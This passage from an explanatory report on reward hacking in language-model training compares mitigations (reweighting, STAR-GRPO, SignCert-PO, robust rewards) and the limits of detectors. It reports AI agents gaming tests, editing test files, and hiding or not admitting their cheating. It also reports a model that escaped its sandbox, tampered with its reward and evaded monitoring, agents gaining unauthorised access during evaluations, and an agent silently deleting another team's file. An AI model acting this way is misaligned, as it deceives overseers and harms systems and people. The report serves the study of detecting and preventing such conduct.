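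The gap in proxy reward shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, which is the goal of reweighting, but true quality falls in both groups. If the loss is one minus the proxy reward and η is 1, a single Group DRO update from equal weights gives 0.45 and 0.55 before the exploit spreads. Afterwards it gives 0.495 and 0.505, so the update barely changes the weights. Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem in models that fit their training data perfectly, but here the losses are small because the reward is wrong.

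In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. When average acceptance is 99.4 percent, any data group containing a quarter of the prompts must have an acceptance rate of at least 97.6 percent, so reweighting would have had almost no difference between such groups to correct.

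Using true quality to set the weights would not solve this, because the weights only determine how much training each group gets. The proxy reward would still determine which answers the training reinforces. A developer who saw both groups getting worse would need to change the reward or stop the run.

Reweighting can also make reward hacking worse. In the next example, an answer key scores the mathematics problems, and a judge model with an undiscovered loophole scores the open questions.

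| Data group | Proxy, before | Proxy, after | True quality, before | True quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Open questions | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The initial losses are 0.3 and 0.7, so one Group DRO update moves the weights to 0.40 and 0.60. Training then concentrates on the group with the loophole, and the policy is likely to find it sooner. The lowest group score on the proxy, which Group DRO tries to raise, goes from 0.30 to 0.72, while the lowest group score on true quality halves. The weights shift back after the open questions score higher than mathematics on the proxy, but by then the policy has learned the exploit.

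The adaptive KL penalty adds to the danger because it lets the policy move further from the reference model on the low-scoring group. In the first section's example, a tenfold cut in the KL penalty raised the share of the best policy's answers that used an exploit from 0.3 to 96 percent. The adaptive penalty can make an almost equally large cut for the low-scoring group.

Reweighting favours hard prompts whose rollout groups contain no correct answers. As the section on rare exploits explained, an exploit gains most in these groups because no correct answers compete with it. In *VeriGate* (2026), when a policy was trained on selected hard mathematics prompts with a process reward model, its reward rose rapidly while its score on a separate answer check stayed almost flat. The problems were so hard that this score stayed near zero for every method tested, so the policy had little chance to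 improve by answering correctly. The study didn't test group reweighting, but extra weight on such a group could reinforce behaviour that raises the reward without improving the answers.

If the hackable group has the highest scores from the start, reweighting helps the developer. Group DRO then moves weight away from it, and Zheng and colleagues' method also tightens its KL penalty. A developer would need to know which of these situations applies before using either method, and can't tell from the proxy reward alone.

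### Weighting answers by whether two scores agree

A second score can provide some of the missing information. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score every answer twice and give it less influence when the training score is much higher than the other, which they call the anchor. This acts on the answers within a rollout group, not on data groups. In their medical experiment, the weight was

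w = e^(−2 × excess), where excess = (training score − anchor score) / 0.1 − 1.645, or zero if that is negative

An answer with a difference of 0.15 keeps its full weight. A difference of 0.2 lowers the weight to 0.49, and 0.3 lowers it to 0.07.

Tian and colleagues apply the weights before calculating the advantages. Suppose a rollout group contains seven answers that score 0 and an exploit that scores 1, and the exploit has a weight of 0.1. Ordinary GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Multiplying the exploit's advantage by 0.1 afterwards would cut it to +0.26, but training would still make the other seven answers less likely because they scored below an unreliable reward. Tian and colleagues prove that under their method the exploit's advantage is at most 0.1 and each of the others has a magnitude of at most about 0.014. They also scale down the whole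 rollout group by its average weight and skip groups with too little reliable evidence.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini graded answers against medical rubrics to provide the training reward, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite provided the anchor without access to the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluated the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
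| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Difference between them | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The training score fell slightly while the independent score rose, so the method reduced exploitation of the training judge. About four-fifths of the difference between the judges' scores remained, although some of that may be because Claude marks more strictly. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from the benefit of using a second judge in any way, such as averaging the two scores.

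The other experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the weights. The policy exploited a mismatch between two ways of splitting text into tokens, so the reward model received different text from what a user would see. Under ordinary training, the reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 and answers reached the length limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but it also trained directly on the score of the correctly converted text. The average weight stayed above 0.98, so most of the protection probably came from scoring the correct text.

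Shared errors limit this method, just as they limit ensembles of reward models. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on the difference between the scores can detect it better than guessing.

### Weighting answers by how easily the update could reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for unreliable rewards using only the reward model itself. They focus on the sign of the advantage, which sets the direction of the update. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's final weights would have to change to reverse that sign:

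margin = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's features from the rollout group's average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/margin, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of +0.6, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 6 from the average. Their margins are 0.6 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the new advantages are +0.4 and −0.6, so training now discourages the answer with the more unusual features.

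The table shows how often a stronger evaluator preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best other remedy | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
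| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On instruction-following, ordinary training left both policies worse than they were before training, and SignCert-PO prevented that. It was the best method in five of the six comparisons, with the largest gains where the policy and reward model were small, and it added almost no computing time. But Ono and colleagues tuned every method by choosing the settings that scored best with the stronger evaluator, which real developers may not have. SignCert-PO also needs a strong enough KL penalty. When the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

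The margin can miss some exploits because of how it is calculated. In the simplified model behind its formula, the advantage is the difference in features multiplied by the reward model's final weights, so the size of the difference cancels out and only its direction affects the margin. An exploit that mainly changes the features the reward model weights most heavily will therefore have a large margin, however large the change. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the method targets only sign errors, and that one badly overrated answer can shift the average and reverse the signs of the other answers' advantages.

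### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A more cautious approach is to treat the true reward as unknown and train the policy to do well under the worst plausible version of it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that behaviour, the guaranteed improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is

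r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the policy's gain in proxy reward, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far its behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. If G is 2 and D is 9, the guarantee is +0.83 at r = 0.9 and −1.25 at r = 0.4. The same policy may therefore be a safe improvement if the proxy is good but could do serious harm if it is poor. If D were 4, the smallest value possible for that gain, the penalty would disappear, because it applies only to changes in behaviour that the gain in proxy reward doesn't require.

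In tests that included traffic control, glucose monitoring and language-model training, this method had the best worst-case reward and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the method maximises that quantity. Liu and colleagues report that no principled way to choose r exists, and they picked the value that gave the best worst-case result. A correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour also does not cover actions that policy never takes, which may include a new exploit.

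Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining reward models are special cases of one formula:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The cautious reward is 1.32 at β = 10, close to the mean of 1.4. It falls to 0.43 at β = 1 and to −0.84 at β = 0.1, close to the lowest score. The common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean approximates the cautious reward when β is large, but at β = 0.1 it gives −6.6, far below the lowest score of −1.

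Ono and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and they warn that the formula is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. If all ten models score an exploit at 2, the cautious reward is 2 at every β. They add that using a single worst case for all answers applies the same correction to reliable and unreliable ones, so they calculate a separate worst case for each answer.

### When a gap between groups is a useful alarm

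A gap in proxy reward between groups is a warning sign of reward hacking when the exploit is available in only one group and the groups would otherwise improve at the same rate. Developers could create such groups by randomly dividing programming problems between an ordinary checker and a more secure one. If the two sets are equally hard, reward rising faster under the ordinary checker suggests hacking. A gap between easy and hard prompts is much harder to interpret, because legitimate learning also produces one.

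For groups that differ in other ways, developers need an independent measure of quality in each group. They can then calculate

excess gain = change in proxy reward − change in independent score

with both scores on the same scale. In the example where the exploit works everywhere, the excess gains are 0.45 for the easy questions and 0.58 for the hard ones. In the example with the loophole, they are 0 for mathematics and 0.70 for open questions. This comparison detects both exploits, whereas the gap in proxy reward narrows in both.

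A second judge model is a weaker independent measure than a hidden test, a known answer or a person's judgment, because it may share the proxy's errors. Developers should keep whichever measure they use out of training, as Tian and colleagues did with Claude, because a policy can learn to exploit any score that affects its updates.

Checking each group separately also takes many more labels. With 100 checked answers per group and a pass rate near half, a change between two checkpoints has to exceed about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 400 answers per group, the threshold falls to about 7 points, but ten groups would then need 4,000 checked answers at each checkpoint. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms, just as testing more often does.

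## What limits these checks

When exploits are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, as the first section's example showed. Exploits are usually rare early in training, when a warning would help most.

### When most flags are wrong

Let b be the share of answers that are exploits, m the share of exploits that the detector misses, and f the share of genuine answers that it wrongly flags. Then

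share of flags that are right = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a detector misses 8.6 percent of exploits (m) and wrongly flags 6.8 percent of genuine answers (f). Both rates are within the range that the ARA researchers report for their Auditor, though its AUCs suggest that it does worse. If 1 percent of 10,000 answers are exploits, then on average the detector catches 91.4 of the 100 exploits and wrongly flags 673.2 of the 9,900 genuine answers. About 12 percent of the flagged answers are therefore exploits, since 91.4 / (91.4 + 673.2) ≈ 0.12.

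| Share of answers that are exploits | Flags per 10,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 688 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 765 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,526 | 60% |
| 50% | 4,910 | 93% |

The last row matches the Auditor's own test. Real rates vary a great deal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often the UK's AI Security Institute found models taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete a cybersecurity task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. At those rates, 66 and 53 percent of the example detector's flags would be correct, respectively. But these were trained models on tasks that reward breaking into systems, and a new exploit in an ordinary training run would start out much rarer.

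An alarm based on the total number of flags can work even if many of them are wrong. The detector flags 6.8 percent of answers if none are exploits and 7.65 percent if 1 percent are. With a sample of about 5,700 answers, a developer could set a threshold that catches this difference four times in five and raises a false alarm one time in twenty. A run that samples 256 answers per step produces that many in 22 steps, which is too slow for the fastest exploit in the CHERRL experiments but fast enough for the others. The method also assumes that f, the share of genuine answers wrongly flagged, stays constant. If the policy changes its style and f rises to 7.65 percent, the chart will look the same as if 1 percent of answers were exploits.

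Reading some of the flagged answers would show which of the two has happened. Even when seven out of eight flags are wrong, a sample of 24 flagged answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one exploit. Without the detector, a developer would need to read about 300 answers for the same chance.

Lowering the reward of flagged answers is riskier because flags then change the model before anyone has checked them. At a 1 percent exploit rate, the penalty falls on about seven genuine answers for every exploit. Suppose four answers in a rollout group of eight are correct, giving each an advantage of +1. If the detector wrongly flags one and its reward drops to zero, its advantage becomes −0.77, and training makes a correct answer less likely. Random mistakes of this kind mostly slow learning, but if they fall on one type of answer, such as unusual but valid proofs, training will gradually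 eliminate that type.

The same penalty may only slow the exploit. Suppose an exploit is the only answer in its group that earns any reward. If the detector catches it, all eight answers score zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. If the detector misses it, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65. With a 0.086 chance of a miss, its average advantage is 0.086 × 2.65, or +0.23, which is small but still positive. A penalty that takes flagged answers below the score of an honest failure would discourage the exploit, but it would also make every wrong flag more harmful.

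False positives can also make people ignore correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's checks on its training environments, which combine tasks with a way of scoring them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why, but someone who has just found seven of eight flags to be wrong has some reason to doubt the next one. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

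Environments may be easier to check than answers because a larger share of them have problems. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. At a base rate of 10 percent, most of the example detector's flags would be correct.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no exploit is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found one if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a reward has a serious exploit. If a search that detects such exploits 70 percent of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 55 percent. If the search detects them only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 76 percent.

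Developers can plant known exploits and count how many a search finds, but the result applies only to exploits like the planted ones. The detection rate for exploits that nobody has imagined remains unknown. The methods in earlier sections all have similar gaps: an Auditor trained on conversation transfers poorly to code, reward models in an ensemble share biases, and SimHack forecasts only loopholes found in its reference runs.

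Comparing two different searches gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose one finds 20 exploits and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second search then found a quarter of the first search's exploits. If its 15 exploits are also a quarter of the total, there are about 60 exploits, and about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to find and miss the same kinds of exploits, because the overlap then overstates the share of all exploits that the second search found.

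Audits before release can miss severe misalignment. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. It had observed that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task, and an audit made up only of solvable tasks could miss that behaviour. But the new exercise tests for a failure Anthropic already knows about, and Anthropic says that identifying the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

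Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results together with the model's remaining failures, its awareness of being evaluated and the limits of monitoring.

A search can also miss behaviour that appears only when models work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. A submission counted as a cheat if it passed an automated check without doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone, and so would have raised little concern if tested one at a time, cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted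 cheat.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to new work. When agents started a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

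These agents influenced one another through messages, without further training, so the results are weak evidence of how an exploit spreads during fine-tuning. They matter for checks on groups of agents because the usual sampling calculations treat answers as independent. A thousand clean runs by separate agents put no useful limit on how often the same agents will cheat once one of them posts a cheat where the others can see it. Developers would probably have to remove a cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

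### Confirming an exploit

Developers need a better measure of quality than the reward to tell whether a flag is right, and in programming they often have one. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark where agents could easily cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs or editing the test files. To detect this cheating, they tried hidden tests, judge models and a check for edited test files, and compared the results with one another and with human review. Judge models worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little.

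That is good news for code, where a judge can often see the evidence of tampering. But developers most need help with ambiguous cases, which are more common in other kinds of task. Legal experts had to check RewardHackBench's professional pairs, and in one of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks, a judge model confirmed far fewer exploits than people did. Developers also can't rely on the model under test to report its own cheating. Axios reports that in the AI Security Institute's evaluations, models often did not admit afterwards that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

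Even a small labelling error can badly distort a measurement when exploits are rare. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5 percent of answers, and 100 of 10,000 answers are exploits. The reviewers will correctly label 95 exploits but also label 495 genuine answers as exploits. A perfect detector would then seem to miss 495 of the 590 labelled exploits, or 84 percent. If an answer is labelled an exploit only when two reviewers agree, and their errors are independent, the label will apply to about 90 real exploits and 25 genuine answers, which is good enough for many purposes. Their errors will not be independent when an answer is written in a way that misleads most people, as with the programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

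Measuring how many exploits a detector misses is harder still, because someone has to find the missed ones. If 1 percent of ordinary answers contain exploits, collecting 500 exploits requires checking about 50,000 answers. Researchers usually avoid this by producing exploits on purpose, but then the measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of exploits they know how to produce.

The independent measure can have loopholes too. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier models hack benchmarks spontaneously, so designers should make benchmarks secure from the start. They identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for such flaws. A developer could audit a hidden test suite this way before relying on it. Because the list comes from past incidents, though, a clean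 audit is weaker evidence that the suite is free of new kinds of flaws.

### When a detector becomes a target

When a detector affects the reward, training also optimises the model's score on the detector, which can teach the model to hide reward hacking instead of stopping. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

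Anthropic gives a mild example of a model exploiting a corrective reward. Early in 2026, it was training Claude Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to earn it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model picked up these habits, and changed the environments that had encouraged them.

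Developers can keep at least one detector out of the reward. If the detector used in training flags less hacking over time but the held-out one does not, the policy may have learned to evade the first detector rather than to stop hacking. The two detectors need to rely on different evidence so that they do not make the same errors. Because a held-out detector cannot discourage hacking during training, developers with only one good detector have to choose whether to use it to prevent hacking or to measure it.

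Developers can also write new tests after training, when the policy can no longer adapt to them. OpenAI did this for some of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra and listed which ones in an updated system card. Similarly, developers can judge a remedy on tests that weren't used to find it. In one study, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to correct 10 alignment failures in other models, with a monitoring agent reading each proposed method before it ran. The researchers report that the methods still worked on evaluations Claude had not seen during the search. That result is more convincing than a high score on the tests Claude was optimizing for.

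A held-out check slowly loses its independence if developers use it to make choices. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model and keep the one with the best held-out score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in the scores is error, only half of that lead is real. Choosing among 20 versions exploits the check's errors far less than thousands of training updates would, so the check remains useful, but its score for the chosen version will be too high. A final test that nobody has used for any earlier choice avoids this bias.

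Keeping checks separate from training also takes engineering work. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on the model's written reasoning, but it found that some runs had done so by accident because of several misconfigurations in its software. Developers who want to keep a check out of training therefore need to verify that it stayed out.

For reinforcement learning, Anthropic built a classifier to catch attempts to escape the training environment and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic does not describe the modification, so outsiders can't judge how well this works.

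### From laboratory experiments to frontier training

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used small models and one or a few loopholes that the researchers already knew about. Even then, EleutherAI found that hacking could be hard to produce. A frontier developer trains on a large and changing collection of environments, many of which may have loopholes that nobody has found.

Anthropic reports that it noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training. The company started with a handful of classifiers and eventually used automated tools to review every environment before and during a run. By spring 2026, however, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each flag, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

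In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and made every repaired environment pass a new review before returning to training. More than 10 percent of the training mix was flagged during this period. The main limit was therefore the time people had to judge and repair what the detectors flagged. Small experiments rarely test this limit because the researchers already know the loophole.

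To find out what this work might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments with known loopholes. Models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. In simulations where another language model supplied the results of every action, it broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

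Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that heavy training on hackable environments can lead to serious misconduct outside them. A missed exploit may therefore cause damage well beyond the task on which the model learned to cheat.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary production runs. All 80 of its environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged somewhat more than a tenth of the environments in its production mix, some of them for other faults. The experiment also used only loopholes that Anthropic's checks had found, and those the checks missed might have a smaller or larger effect. Anthropic believes its investment in checking is a major reason why its production models behave better, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and this comparison does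 not isolate the effect of the checks. Anthropic also reports that alignment training can substantially reduce hacking and that flawed environments are not the only cause of the July incidents.

### Tests of finished models

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a frontier training run, but they can test the resulting model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, agents must free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file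 that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
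| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be explained by sampling error, but the low scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheats in about one of every 125 runs in every scenario. It could also mean that the model cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would be a serious problem for anyone whose work resembles that scenario. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still cheat in up to 11 percent of similar scenarios, at 95 percent confidence.

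The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11 percent, the lowest of any model. According to IT Brew, the next lowest is 39 percent, for Muse Spark 1.3, and Grok reaches 78 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scores well below Grok on both tests, so the tests agree more on how the two models compare than on their exact rates. Mazeika adds that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the wording of a prompt may also affect the rates.

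According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does business with companies whose models it ranks. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it, and it sells AI laboratories private testing before release. The tracker's changelog records a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, and Gray Swan developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia. None of this shows bias, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got the worst score in the table even though Google DeepMind is on Gray Swan's list. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the test harder for others to check.

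Because the tracker tests finished models, it cannot show why a model's hacking rate is low. OpenAI may have prevented hacking during training, or later training may have suppressed it. Running the same scenarios on successive checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the results were not used in the reward.
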